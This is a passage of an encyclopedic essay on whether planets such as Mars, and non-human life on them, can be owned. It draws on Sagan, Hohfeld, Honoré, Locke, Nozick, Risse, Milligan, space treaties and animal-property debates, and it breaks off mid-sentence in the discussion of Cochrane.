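# Ownership Rights and Moral Claims over Planets and Non-Human Life

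## What does it mean to say that a planet belongs to someone?

Writers on the ethics of space settlement ask who, if anyone, has the right to decide what happens to a planet, and what people would owe to any life they found there. They draw on moral philosophy, property theory and space law. One much-quoted starting point is a remark by the astronomer Carl Sagan in his book *Cosmos* (1980).

Sagan had worked on Viking, the NASA mission that landed on Mars in 1976. Both landers carried experiments to detect life, and the results were "at best, ambiguous", according to The Planetary Society's *Cosmos with Cosmos Episode 5* (2013). In a chapter called "Blues for a Red Planet", Sagan imagined a time, centuries off, when aircraft, rovers and finally people would have explored the whole surface of Mars, and asked what humans should do with the planet then. He found the question chilling because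 of how people had treated the Earth, and answered that if Mars has life, people should do nothing with the planet. Popova (2012), in *Carl Sagan’s Message to Mars Explorers, with a Gentle Warning*, reprints the passage, which includes the line "Mars then belongs to the Martians, even if the Martians are only microbes."

Sagan called an independent biology on a nearby planet "a treasure beyond assessing" and held that preserving it must come before any other use of Mars. He did not appeal to purchase, inheritance, first occupation or work on the soil, the usual grounds for a claim to land. His reason depends mostly on the life being independent. If microbes found on Mars turned out to be related to Earth's, carried over by a meteorite billions of years ago, a title based on long residence would survive the discovery, but Sagan's reason would lose much of its force. Mark Lupisella, a NASA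 engineer, makes the same distinction in *The Value of Martian Microbes* (2005). All known life seems to descend from one ancestor, so biologists have a single example to reason from, and he suggests that a separate origin could matter in ways that a related one would not.

Nobody has confirmed life on Mars, living or extinct. One rock that the Perseverance rover examined contains a "potential biosignature", which NASA's JPL (2025), in *Perseverance's SHERLOC Finds Organic Molecules in 'Bright Angel'*, uses to mean something that might have a biological origin but needs more study. *Rosetta Stone for Mars* (Anderson, 2026) describes the newest evidence, from a paper in *Science* of 29 October 2026. A 4.1-billion-year-old Martian meteorite holds large amounts of manganese oxide, a common by-product of microbes on Earth, though this does not prove that microbes made it. Even if they did, Sagan's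 condition would remain open, because every Martian microbe may have died billions of years ago, leaving no Martians for the planet to belong to.

### Three readings of "belongs"

"Mars belongs to the Martians" can mean at least three things. On the ownership reading, the Martians own Mars as a farmer owns a field. On the protection reading, they have a claim against being harmed or displaced. On the home reading, they are part of Mars as a heron is part of a marsh.

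Protection without ownership is common. Someone asleep in a tent on open moorland may own no part of the moor, yet anyone who drives a bulldozer over the tent wrongs the sleeper. The home reading is harder to pin down. By itself it states a fact of natural history, which puts no duty on anyone without a moral premise, such as that people ought not to break up a community of living things in the place where it arose. But it covers the ice and rock as well as the microbes, while the protection reading covers ice and rock only so far as the microbes need them.

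Suppose microbes live in brine under a single Martian crater, and settlers land on the opposite side of the planet with equipment so clean that nothing they do ever reaches the crater. If the microbes own all of Mars, the settlers are trespassing. If the microbes have only a claim against harm and displacement, the settlers have done them no wrong. On the home reading, the answer depends on whether the far side counts as part of the microbes' home, which is at least partly a question for ecologists.

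Sagan wanted people to do *nothing* with Mars, even on its far side, and only the ownership reading supports that conclusion directly. A defender of the protection reading must add that no crewed ship is clean enough to avoid contamination, and that contamination in one place may spread. This premise about risk is plausible. Lupisella warns that a human mission would raise unusual contamination problems and that keeping native life intact could prove very costly. But the premise is empirical, so better engineering could weaken it, while a claim of ownership would not depend on engineering.

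### What the owner of a field has

How much the ownership reading would give the Martians depends on what ownership contains. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld complained in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913) that courts used the word "right" for several different relations. He sorted these relations by what each implies for the other party. Suppose Ada owns a plot of land called Whiteacre (a traditional lawyers' name for an imaginary plot), and Ben is her neighbour.

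A claim is a right in the strict sense. Ada's claim that Ben stay off Whiteacre is the same fact as Ben's duty to Ada to stay off it, so a claim cannot exist unless someone has a corresponding duty.

A liberty, which Hohfeld preferred to call a "privilege", is the absence of a duty. Ada may walk across Whiteacre because Ada has no duty to keep off it. This means only that Ben has no claim that Ada stay away. People often confuse Ada's liberty to walk there with a claim against interference because the two usually occur together. Hohfeld distinguished them with the example of a shrimp salad. Its owners can give a guest permission to eat it if the guest can, without promising not to interfere. Neither the guest's eating the salad nor the owners' snatching it away would then be wrong.

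A power is the ability to change legal relations by choice. Ada can sell Whiteacre, lease it or abandon it, and each act changes what she and everyone else may do there. A power can be worth money. If Ada posts Ben a letter offering the land for $10,000 when it is worth $15,000, Ben can create a contract by posting an acceptance, and Hohfeld valued this power at about $5,000. The power lasts for a reasonable time unless Ada withdraws the offer first. Hohfeld added a fourth relation, immunity, which is freedom from someone else's power. Ada has an immunity against Ben because he cannot sell Whiteacre without her consent.

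On land that nobody owns, each visitor has a liberty to walk but no claim to keep others out, so a right to explore Mars does not include a right to fence off part of it. The protection reading of Sagan gives the Martians only claims, while the ownership reading also gives them powers, which Hohfeld defined in terms of volitional control. Microbes have no volitional control, so a guardian would have to exercise those powers for them.

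In his 1961 essay "Ownership", the Oxford jurist Tony Honoré listed the "incidents", or standard components, that an owner has in a mature legal system. The *Editorial introduction to 'Ownership' by A. M. Honoré (1961)* (2012) describes him as internationally known for his work on ownership, legal causation and Roman law. Teachers of property law still use the list, as in the Harvard lecture notes on the Ames Foundation website. Here is the list for Ada's plot, with the nearest of Hohfeld's terms beside each item.

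| Incident | For the owner of Whiteacre | Hohfeld's term |
|---|---|---|
| Right to possess | Ada has exclusive physical control and can put Ben out | Claim |
| Right to use | Ada can farm it, camp on it or leave it idle | Liberty |
| Right to manage | Ada decides who else uses it, and how | Power |
| Right to the income | Ada keeps the rent | Claim |
| Right to the capital | Ada can sell it, or strip off the topsoil and ruin it | Power and liberty |
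| Right to security | Other people cannot make themselves its owners against Ada's will | Immunity |
| Transmissibility | Ada can pass it to heirs, and they to theirs | Power |
| Absence of term | Ada's ownership has no expiry date | None; it concerns duration |
| Duty to prevent harm | Ada must not use it to flood Ben's field | Duty |
| Liability to execution | A court can take it to pay Ada's debts | Liability |
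| Residuary character | When a lease ends, the tenant's rights go back to Ada | None; it settles where lapsed rights go |

Honoré thought that someone could own a thing without having every incident of ownership. Ada would still own Whiteacre if a law forbade its sale. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property* makes clear that which incidents are essential remains in dispute. The popular phrase "bundle of rights" confuses the matter further, since only some of the items are rights in Hohfeld's strict sense. *‘Standard Jural Relations of Ownership’* combines Honoré's and Hohfeld's schemes to show that the bundle also contains privileges, powers and immunities, each matched by a corresponding legal position held by other people.

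Only part of the list applies to Martian microbes. Possession and use make some sense, because the microbes occupy their brine and live off it, but rent and sale don't. The right to the capital includes a liberty to destroy, so a full owner of Mars, microbe or human, would be free to wreck the planet, limited only by the duty to prevent harm to others. Full ownership is therefore poorly suited to preserving Mars, as Sagan wanted, because it leaves preservation to the owner's choice.

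### Owning land and governing it

Saying that land belongs to a people can also be a demand for sovereignty, the authority to make and enforce rules in a territory. When independence movements said that a country belonged to its inhabitants, they usually meant that the inhabitants, rather than a distant empire, should make its laws, not that they held the deeds to every farm. Sovereignty differs from property. Ada can sell Whiteacre to a foreigner without changing the national border, and the state can tax Whiteacre and restrict building on it without owning it.

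*Property and Sovereignty*, by the philosopher Morris Cohen (1927), is the classic account of how ownership and political rule differ and how they overlap. Cohen explains that the Romans distinguished *dominium*, an individual's rule over things, from *imperium*, the prince's rule over all individuals. Feudal Europe did not separate the two. A baron who held land also held court there, nominated the priest and decided whom a ward would marry. As late as the eighteenth century, the Prince of Hesse could sell his subjects to the King of England as soldiers.

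Cohen's more lasting point was that modern property can give owners power over other people. A property right, on his account, is a relation between an owner and other people with respect to a thing, and its essence is the right to exclude. If others need the thing to live, the owner can use that right to make them do what the owner wants. Cohen's example was Laban in the Book of Genesis, who controls the cattle and the daughters that Jacob desires, so Jacob has to serve him. Cohen offered this as a reason to judge property law by the standards people apply to governments, not as an argument against private property. On Mars, where settlers would depend on manufactured air, whoever owned the air plant would in practice govern the town.

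Thomas Merrill, in *Property and Sovereignty, Information and Audience*, agrees with Cohen that private property and political sovereignty are alternative forms of government. But he denies that more of one simply means less of the other, because owners who want strong protection against strangers need a good deal of help from the state. In *Property and Sovereignty: How to Tell the Difference*, Arthur Ripstein objects to blending the two at all. He warns against two mistakes, treating property as a kind of stewardship and treating sovereignty as ownership on a large scale. Talk of nations "owning" planets can easily lead to the second mistake.

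Cohen also wrote that the world of nature, apart from organized society, contains things but no property rights. If so, a Mars with only microbes on it has no owner, and the question of ownership arises only once people arrive with their laws. In John Locke's theory, by contrast, people can create property through labour before any government exists. Either way, it makes no sense to call microbes sovereign, because they neither make nor enforce rules.

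### Two questions in one sentence

Three further ideas account for much of what people sometimes try to explain by ownership. A being has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Something has intrinsic value if it is valuable in itself, apart from its use to anyone; a canyon might have intrinsic value even though nobody can wrong it. Stewardship is responsibility for looking after something, with or without owning it. A trustee, who holds property for another person's benefit, is a borderline case between an owner and a steward, and the lawyers whom Hohfeld quotes disagreed about how to classify trustees. James Barr Ames called the trustee the owner of the land, while John Salmond thought the trustee was in essence "a mere agent" whom legal theory treats as an owner.

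Sagan's word "treasure" fits more than one of these ideas. If the microbes are a treasure to science, destroying them deprives scientists of them. If they have intrinsic value, destroying them is bad even if no scientist ever hears of it. If they have moral standing, destroying them wrongs the microbes themselves. Lupisella reads Sagan in this last sense and wonders whether the remark implies "rights" for microbes, a step that the philosopher Kelly Smith resists. Opinions varied widely at workshops that the American Association for the Advancement of Science held on the matter. Some participants thought that only rational creatures deserve protection, a view Lupisella calls "rational-centric", while others took the "cosmocentric" view that the universe at large has value.

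People face two questions about a planet like Mars. The first is how to settle claims against one another, such as who may land where and who pays for damage. The second is what they owe to beings and places that are not human. Property law developed around disputes between people, but Sagan borrowed its vocabulary to express a duty towards microbes, not to dispute who owns what.

Who owns something and what may be done to it are separate questions. If two mining companies wanted the same ice and the ice had microbes in it, a court could award the deposit to whichever company arrived first. That would end the companies' dispute without settling whether the winner may melt the ice. If the companies instead agreed that nobody may melt it, they would still have to decide who may take samples, who monitors the site and who pays for the monitoring.

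## Can people come to own a planet, singly or in common?

If nature contains no property, as Cohen held, then any land with an owner must once have had a first owner, who took it when it belonged to nobody. Philosophers call this original acquisition. On Earth it mostly happened long ago, and many chains of title include a theft. Nobody has yet acquired land on Mars this way. In Reason's *Space Is an Opportunity To Rethink Property Rights*, the philosopher Rebecca Lowe treats space as a chance to get original acquisition right from the start.

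### Locke's argument from labour

The best-known theory of original acquisition comes from John Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689). Locke believed God had given the Earth to humankind in common, and he wanted to explain how one person could come to own part of it without asking everyone else. His argument has five steps.

1. People own themselves. Everyone "has a Property in his own Person", and nobody else has a right to it. Later writers call this self-ownership.
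2. Because people own themselves, they own the labour of their bodies and the work of their hands.
3. Someone who takes a thing out of its natural state mixes labour with it, and so joins to it something that person already owns.
4. Other people have no right to the labour, so they lose their common right to the thing it has gone into.
5. This holds at least where the taker leaves "enough, and as good" for others, a condition that philosophers now call the Lockean proviso.

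Locke considers someone who gathers acorns in a wood and eats them. He asks whether the acorns became that person's when they were digested, eaten, boiled, brought home or picked up. He answers that it was when they were picked up, because that labour first set them apart from the common stock. He adds that the gatherer did not need the consent of all mankind, since people would have starved in the midst of plenty if they had needed it.

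Locke then extended the argument to land. Farmers own as much land as they till, improve and can use the product of. If grass rots on the ground inside an enclosure, that part of the land counts as waste and anyone else may take it. Locke also thought that enclosure helped the people outside the fence. If ten cultivated acres supply as much as a hundred wild ones, a farmer who encloses ten has in effect given ninety acres to mankind.

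Part of Locke's theory applies very well to Mars. He credited labour with at least nine tenths of the value of useful things, and a Martian greenhouse would owe nearly all of its value to the people who built it. His starting point, that God gave the Earth to humankind, applies badly. He cites Psalm 115:16 for it but leaves out the half of the verse that reserves the heavens for God. A secular Lockean can start instead from a planet that nobody owns. But Locke's proviso protected people who already had a share in the common. If nobody has a share in Mars, a Lockean needs some other reason why the first arrival must leave anything for the next.

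### How much of Mars does a settler get?

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974) gives a reason to limit how people may acquire unowned things. Everybody is at liberty, in Hohfeld's sense, to use an unowned thing until someone takes it, after which only the owner is. Each taking therefore changes everyone else's situation, and Nozick thought the purpose of the Lockean proviso was to make sure that the change does not leave them worse off.

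The libertarian philosopher Nozick held that a person has a right to a thing only if someone first acquired it justly and every later transfer was just. His theory therefore depends on original acquisition being possible, but he questioned how much a person could come to own by mixing labour with something unowned. He asked whether a private astronaut who clears a place on Mars would own the whole planet, the whole uninhabited universe or just one plot. He raised, without settling, the possibility that the astronaut would own only the smallest area in which the work reduces disorder. He thought that somebody who builds a fence around a territory would presumably own only the fence and the land directly beneath it.

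Nozick also asks why mixing something one owns with something one doesn't should transfer ownership at all. If he pours a can of tomato juice into the sea, and its molecules (made radioactive so that he can check) spread evenly through the water, he has presumably wasted his juice rather than gained the sea. So mixing can be a way of losing what one has.

Perhaps labour creates ownership because it makes things more valuable. Nozick replies that it would then be unclear why the worker should own the whole object rather than only the added value. He thought nobody had yet devised a workable scheme for owning added value alone. He also notes that some labour makes things less valuable, as when somebody sprays pink enamel paint on a piece of driftwood.

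Lowe proposes that people compete for temporary plots on the Moon by paying a kind of rent into a fund, which would help more people to compete. They would keep all the profit from what they did there. She takes this from Henry George, the nineteenth-century American economist who thought that people should own what they produce but share the value of natural resources. She also proposes rebates, based on Locke, for uses that avoid waste or meet urgent need. Her scheme doesn't have to settle how much land someone gains by working on it, because the market and the administrators set the size of the plots. But somebody must first have the authority to set up the fund and shut out people who won't pay, and labour doesn't give anyone that authority.

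Locke's argument works much better for things that people can carry. Acorns and pitchers of water from a public fountain, both Locke's examples, have clear boundaries, so it's fairly easy to say what the labour went into. A crew that drills ice on Mars and melts it has a decent Lockean case for owning the water, but a much weaker one for owning the ice field.

Even if the boundaries were clear, whoever acquires land would give everyone else a duty to keep off it, and critics doubt that one person can impose duties on millions of strangers who are that person's moral equals. Bas van der Vossen, in *Imposing Duties and Original Appropriation*, defends Locke by arguing that the taker creates no new obligation and only changes the facts to which existing obligations apply. For instance, drivers must brake when a pedestrian steps onto a crossing because they already have a duty not to run people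 over. *Does Initial Appropriation Create New Obligations?* rejects this defence on the ground that new obligations bring a distinctive kind of variation in what people must do across possible circumstances. The comparison with the pedestrian seems right for a settler's hut or air tank, because people already have a duty not to wreck what keeps someone alive. It seems wrong for a square kilometre that the settler has merely marked out, because the dispute is about whether people have a duty to respect whatever others mark out.

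### A square kilometre of ice

The proviso matters most where something is scarce, and useful sites in space may be very scarce. Elvis, Krolikowski and Milligan (2021) warn that the many lunar missions of the coming decade are likely to converge on a few small sites and interfere with one another.

Suppose a crew of twenty lands on a dry world with five usable deposits of ice, each a square kilometre in area and two metres thick, and fences off one of them. The deposit holds about 1.8 million tonnes. If the crew recycles its water and loses only a tonne per person each year, the ice will last about 90,000 years.

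On Nozick's remark about fences, the crew would gain only the ground under its fence. A fence four kilometres long and ten centimetres wide covers 400 square metres, or 0.04 per cent of the deposit. Locke's test of how much the crew can use also gives it only a small part of the ice. His rule against spoilage limits the crew's claim less than it seems to, though. Locke tied waste to rotting, and he accepted that people could build up larger holdings once they had agreed to value gold, which does not decay. Ice in a permanent freeze does not decay either.

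Even if fencing did count as enough labour, the proviso could still prevent ownership. Nozick distinguishes a stringent version from a weaker one, and under the stringent version nobody could ever own an ice deposit on a world with a limited supply. That version forbids any taking that deprives other people of the chance to acquire something similar. If four more crews fence the other four deposits and a sixth crew then finds none left, the fifth crew's fence was wrongful. The fourth crew therefore took the last deposit that anyone could rightfully take and left the fifth with nothing it could acquire, so the fourth crew's fence was wrongful too. By the same reasoning, so were the third, the second and the first.

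Nozick preferred the weaker version, which forbids taking something if that leaves others unable to use freely what they could use before. Four crews may then fence their deposits, as long as the fifth stays open to everybody and doesn't become too crowded. If the fifth crew wants to fence that one too, it must compensate the people it shuts out.

How much the fifth crew owes depends on what we compare the newcomers' situation with. Suppose the sixth crew could have dug its own ice from an open deposit with ten hours of work per tonne. If the fifth crew sells ice for the equivalent of eight hours, the newcomers are better off than they would be with the open deposit. If it charges fifteen, they are worse off. But perhaps the right comparison is with a world where nobody had surveyed the ice, and finding and digging it would have taken twenty hours. Then a price of fifteen is acceptable. Nozick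 concedes that fixing this baseline needs more investigation than he gives it. Until someone fixes it, the proviso doesn't settle what the fifth crew may charge.

Nozick is clearer about emergencies. He holds that the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever they like, even if other holes once existed and dried up, though the case would be different if the owner's special precautions had saved the hole. Likewise, if a dust storm ruined four of the five deposits, the rights of the crew with the last clean one would shrink through no fault of its own. The owner of the only island in an area also may not order a castaway off it as a trespasser, so a crew that crash-landed beside the fence could come in.

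A crew that baked its water out of ordinary rock would be in a different position. Nozick gives the example of a medical researcher who makes a new drug from chemicals that anyone can get. The researcher may sell it only on their own terms, because making the drug deprives nobody of anything they had.

Nozick believed that a free market would never breach the proviso. He allowed that the question could arise in a catastrophe or on a desert island, but thought private property makes a society so productive that hardly anyone falls below the baseline. That may be true of a rich country with many suppliers. A new settlement on a dry planet is very much like a desert island, so his exception would be the normal case there, at least for the first few generations.

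### Does everyone own it already?

People who think a planet belongs to all humanity must also justify that claim. As Nozick says, anyone who believes a group jointly owns a territory must show how the group got rights there that outsiders lack. The American philosopher Edward Feser made a similar argument in a 2005 essay, which Samizdata's *Ownership and the universe* quotes at length.

Feser considers a pebble on the asteroid Eros, a cubic foot of lava a mile underground, a polar icecap on Mars, an ant on a floating leaf in the Pacific, and the Andromeda galaxy. He finds it very odd to say that Smith, who has never left the Earth, owns the pebble, and just as odd to say that everybody does. He asks whether the entire universe became human property when *Homo sapiens* evolved and, if only the Earth did, why only the Earth. If things become common property once people can affect them, he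 asks why they don't go to the particular explorers who can do so. When Smith reaches a distant island and builds a hut, Feser says, we can at least understand why he might claim to own it, whether or not he is right. Jones, who lives thousands of miles away and had no part in the journey, has no similar connection to the island.

This is a good argument against the idea that everyone holds the Martian icecap the way Ada holds Whiteacre. It is less effective against Mathias Risse, a Harvard philosopher who defends common ownership of the Earth in a thinner sense. In the Carnegie Council's *Mathias Risse on Justice and Common Ownership of the Earth* (2010), he takes the idea from seventeenth-century debates about European expansion and replaces its theology with two premises. One is that the Earth, apart from what people have added to it, is "simply there", so nobody has a special entitlement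 to it. The other is that everyone needs its spaces and resources, if only to survive. He infers that any two people have symmetrical entitlements to the Earth.

Risse compares common ownership of the Earth to the old common in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where any resident of the city could graze cattle but a Bostonian could not. He holds that all humans likewise have an equal opportunity to use the Earth, and he rejects dividing it into equal portions. Risse thinks that if the population of the United States fell to two, it would be wrong for them to keep everyone else out with border surveillance, because they would be claiming far more of the common Earth than their numbers justify. He also argues that islanders who lose their country to the rising sea have a right, as co-owners of the Earth, to move elsewhere and need not ask for this as charity.

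So Risse has an answer to Feser. His claim concerns how people stand towards one another when they divide up something none of them made, and it doesn't require Jones to have done anything to the island. Whether this counts as ownership is a separate question. In *On Collective Ownership of the Earth* (2014), Anna Stilz finds that Risse uses the idea as a standpoint for judging claims to land, as a natural right to use the Earth to meet basic needs, and as a test that property laws must keep passing. She thinks the right of use is a weak form of ownership, since it includes possession and use. But she asks which incidents of ownership humanity still has in her house and backyard if she owns them under New Jersey law. It's hard to name any, and what remains looks more like a moral limit on property law than a title.

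Risse's argument is about the Earth, and only one of its two premises holds for Mars. The premise that the planet is simply there, not made by people, is even more plainly true of Mars, because people have added so little to it. But people don't need Mars, since they can meet their basic needs without it and would die there within minutes without a life-support system. Because the argument also depends on need, its conclusion doesn't follow for Mars at present.

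Risse's reasoning could later extend to other planets. If the Earth became uninhabitable, everybody would need somewhere else to go, and the reasoning would apply to any place that could take them. Alternatively, people might settle on Mars and have children there, who would need Mars while people on Earth still would not. On the model of the Cambridge common, the settlers would then be the townspeople and everyone on Earth would be a Bostonian, which is not what defenders of space as a common possession have in mind.

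Still, if two astronauts claimed all of Mars and kept everyone else out, that would seem wrong too, even if everyone on Earth were comfortable. The premise that nobody has a special entitlement to the planet is enough to explain why. It rules out the astronauts' claim, but it doesn't show that everyone else owns Mars, because it would be just as true if nobody owned it.

### Property as a means to survival

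Some defenders of private property in space don't rely on a theory of first taking, but argue that governments should create property rights there for their consequences. Tony Milligan (2011), in *Property rights and the duty to extend human life*, calls this the argument from duty. On this argument, humanity has a duty to secure its own survival, and in the long run it can do so only by spreading beyond the Earth. That requires efficient, repeatable launches and the exploration of nearby space. The opportunity may last only a few centuries, so people have a duty to take it now. The best and perhaps only way to do that is to attract private investment, and investors want property. Governments should therefore recognise private property in natural objects in space, and enforce it as far as they can.

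Milligan separates a weak conclusion about ownership, which covers small bodies such as mineral-rich asteroids, from a strong one that extends to land on the Moon and planets. Neither depends on planting flags or mixing labour, which he counts in the argument's favour. He thinks Lockean considerations may help to sort out claims within an existing system of private property, but can't justify having the system. In his part of Lowe and Milligan's *Can you own the moon?*, he again rejects Locke's framework for space, arguing that the solar system is so unlike the Earth that it would need a new type of economy.

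Milligan thinks it slightly over-optimistic to expect licences to extract minerals to be incentive enough, since investors would face a long wait and heavy losses, and would want a security they could transfer. He was also sceptical, in 2011, that private companies could deliver. Companies have since built reusable rockets without title to any land in space. This supports the argument's reliance on private enterprise but weakens its claim that property rights are necessary, at least for launches. Mining may be different. Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, which opposes the privatisation of space, describes uncertainty over ownership as a bigger deterrent to investors than the technology.

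Milligan accepts a duty to extend human life, but holds that it gives people only defeasible reasons, which other considerations can outweigh. If the survival of the species trumped every other interest, it would also trump the interests of individual humans and turn them into vehicles for the species' survival. He calls this attitude close to "species fanaticism".

He then looks for duties that might conflict with it, and chooses the duty to live more justly and with more care for the environment. Settling the solar system would probably require genetically modifying people and other creatures, and therefore experimenting on animals. Journeys beyond it would need nuclear technology. If the strong conclusion is under consideration, there may also be a duty to other worlds, which he tentatively describes as concerning the integrity of pristine environments. He offers no formula for resolving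 conflicts between duties. The case for settlement would be stronger if settlement could relieve the present climate crisis, but it would come too late. Against settlement, he cites humanity's long neglect of its duties to the non-human, which might call for something like restorative justice.

Milligan notes that Charles Cockell and James Schwartz, who also write on the ethics of space, see little or no real conflict between settlement and environmental concern. Milligan's examples are uneven, since an asteroid mine needs no genetically modified animals. But he doesn't need them for his main point, which is that anyone who says the duty to extend human life can never be overridden has to accept any harm to anyone for its sake.

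Milligan is also uncomfortable with the idea that humanity owns the Moon together. If another party had vital interests there, humans could say that the Moon is close and affects their daily lives. This might be a strong reason to ask the others not to meddle with it, but Milligan doubts it would show that humans own the Moon and the others don't. In his view, talk of shared ownership works only because nobody directs it at such a party. People use it to refuse other people who want part of the Moon for themselves. A claim that holds only among humans is an odd sort of ownership, since an owner can normally exclude everyone else. On Mars, which is far away and may have inhabitants, humanity's case against another party would be weaker still.

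### What the treaties allow

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 states have joined, is the foundation of space law. Under Article I, the exploration and use of outer space are to benefit all countries and "shall be the province of all mankind". Under Article II, outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, is "not subject to national appropriation" by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means.

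Under Article 11 of the 1979 Moon Agreement, the Moon and its natural resources "are the common heritage of mankind". The Outer Space Treaty, by contrast, makes only the exploration and use of space the province of everyone. It gives a country without rockets the right to go to the Moon when it can. The Moon Agreement would also give that country some share in the proceeds of other people's mines, because Article 11 commits the parties to set up an international regime for mining with an "equitable sharing" of the benefits. The same article bars states, organisations and individuals from owning the surface, the subsurface or resources "in place". The agreement also covers the other bodies of the solar system, so it would apply to Mars.

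The Moon Agreement has had little effect. Silk (2024) points out in *Should Space Belong to Everyone?* that no major spacefaring nation has ratified it. He compares it with the International Seabed Authority, which is supposed to share out the profits of deep-sea mining but had not authorised any commercial mining when he wrote.

Lowe reports that hardly anyone accepts the argument that Article II leaves individuals free to stake claims because it mentions only *national* appropriation. Article VI, which O'Brien quotes in *Is outer space a de jure common-pool resource?*, makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. A state that evicted foreigners from a citizen's plot on Mars would also be acting much like its sovereign. *Celestial Anarchy* accepts that the treaty stops states from supporting private titles, but argues that people could enforce property rights without states,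 as they have sometimes done on Earth. If Merrill is right that strong protection against strangers takes substantial state help, such titles would be fragile.

Most of the legal argument is now about materials taken from the ground. A 2015 United States law entitles American citizens to own, transport and sell the space resources they obtain, but disclaims any American ownership of a celestial body. It covers only "abiotic" resources, so it gives nobody a right to Martian microbes. According to Silk, Luxembourg, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States launched in 2020, state that extracting space resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation".

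Locke had drawn nearly the same distinction. He held that a fish from the ocean, "that great and still remaining Common of Mankind", belongs to whoever catches it. He also distinguished the original common of the world from an English common, which people keep open by agreement. Nobody may enclose part of an English common without the other commoners' consent, but a commoner with a right to the ore there owns what they dig. If the Outer Space Treaty is such an agreement, even a Lockean should object to fencing the ice field but may still approve of removing the ice. Ice, however, does not replenish itself as fish do. A company could melt the whole square kilometre without ever owning the deposit and leave nothing for anyone else. The distinction between owning a deposit and owning what is taken from it therefore protects others only if some rule limits how much each may remove.

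The United Nations is trying to agree on such rules through a working group of its Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS). COPUOS's *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, of October 2025, separates ideas on which members broadly agreed from the rest. The clause stating that extraction is not inherently appropriation was still in dispute, according to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025). A COPUOS draft preamble describes space resources as "an integral part of outer space", but the line is in square brackets, which mark text that states have not settled. If that line is right, Article II arguably covers ice in the ground as fully as the ground itself.

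The working group published a consolidated draft in September 2026. *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) describes how the group's chair selected, combined or removed the earlier alternatives. The principles will not be binding, and states can still change them. The first of six planned meetings took place on 24 September, and the group is aiming for consensus by 2027, according to the United Nations' *Outer Space* (2026). Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) told the committee in July that only a few countries can extract space resources, which should benefit all humankind. Marcia Smith's *Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"* (2026) reports that on 3 November the American president proclaimed an aspiration to settle the solar system and beyond. Article II does not stop people from living on Mars, but it does stop their government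 from gaining title through their occupation.

Babie (2025), in *Beautiful Craterfront Property for Sale!*, thinks that a system of private property in the Moon can be created, and very likely will be. He argues that a country that creates one must still explain why one person's rights there should prevail over everyone else's.

### Land that belongs to nobody

The idea of unowned land has been used to justify taking land where people already lived. European lawyers used the term *terra nullius*, "nobody's land", for territory that a state could acquire by occupying it. British colonisers applied it to Australia, where people had lived for tens of thousands of years. In 1992 the High Court of Australia rejected the doctrine in *Mabo v Queensland* and recognised that native title could survive colonisation.

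Locke's theory could be used in the same way. He granted that an American Indian who kills a deer owns the deer, but he wrote of the "vacant places of America" and valued the yield of an uncultivated American acre at less than a thousandth of an English acre's. He based claims to land on tilling and improvement, so a people who lived by hunting could own what they caught but have no claim to the ground, which made their land look empty.

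Some critics link this history to talk of settling space. A piece in Sapiens argues that words like "manifest destiny" project violent colonial ideologies from Earth into the solar system. The obvious reply is that settling a lifeless Mars would dispossess no one, whereas colonists in Australia took people's homes and livelihoods. Lowe's account supports this reply, because she traces the Aboriginal claim to a long and complex connection with the land as well as to having been there first. Settlers on a sterile planet would break no such connection.

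That seems right about the first landing, but it applies less clearly to what follows. E-International Relations' *What's Wrong with Outer Space Colonialism?* argues that violence and coercion uphold territorial property on the Moon or Mars as they do on Earth. The sixth crew, facing five fences, would be subject to that coercion. The objection doesn't show that all property there is unjust, since Nozick's weaker proviso is meant to protect latecomers. But it does show that the matter isn't settled by the planet having been empty when the first crew landed.

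The reply also depends on somebody having checked for life. The British said the country belonged to nobody even though they could see the people whose land they took. Microbes under a crater would be much easier to miss, and Mars would count as vacant under a test for farms, or even for animals, whether or not microbes lived there.

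## Can non-human life be owned, or be an owner?

To decide whether land was vacant, lawyers looked for people. Animals did not count as occupiers, because the law treats them as things that people own or may come to own. Bradshaw (2018), in *Animal Property Rights*, illustrates this with *Pierson v. Post*, an 1805 New York case that often opens American property law courses. One hunter was pursuing a fox when another killed and claimed it. Bradshaw writes that teachers have gone through the case thousands of times without seriously discussing whether the fox itself might own its body, or even the land where the hunters found it.

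Martian microbes raise the same two questions. If a spacecraft brought some back to Earth in a sealed tube, a laboratory would possess them much as the hunter possessed the fox. Sagan instead treated the microbes as the owners of Mars. Philosophers and lawyers have examined both possibilities for animals in some detail, and they disagree about what characteristics a being needs to own a place.

### Animals as property

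Gary Francione, an American law professor, argues that animals cannot get justice as long as people own them, just as slaves could not. The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane (2009) responds to this argument in *Ownership and justice for animals*. Francione holds that an owned animal's interests are commodities too, which its owner may trade away for profit. He thinks laws against cruelty only make lawmakers weigh the animal's interests against human ones and forbid the suffering they consider "unnecessary", so the animal loses whenever its owner has something important to lose. On his account, this is why much of this legislation exempts intensive farms and research laboratories.

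Cochrane agrees that treating animals as mere commodities is incompatible with recognising their moral standing, but he denies that owning them requires treating them that way. He follows Honoré's view that an owner need not have every incident of ownership, and infers that lawmakers can restrict any incident. For example, Britain bans the production of foie gras. The ban burdens farmers and chefs and benefits the geese, so it gives the geese a right even though people own them. Property can also have rights without contradiction, since shareholders own a company but the company holds rights in its own name.

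That leaves the question of equality, since people do not own one another. Cochrane takes equality to mean giving equal weight to equal interests, and asks whether animals share the human interest in not having an owner. He tests the three incidents of ownership that people find most objectionable when the property is human.

Possession harms most adults because they form, revise and pursue plans for their own lives. Small children can't yet do this, and parents control them with stair gates and compulsory schooling without harming them. Cochrane thinks his cat is in much the same position as a small child, but a fox is not. Someone who traps a fox takes it from its home and companions and leaves it afraid for its life, so Cochrane sees a strong reason against taking any animal from the wild. He leaves open whether apes and dolphins have an even stronger interest in liberty, closer to an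 adult human's.

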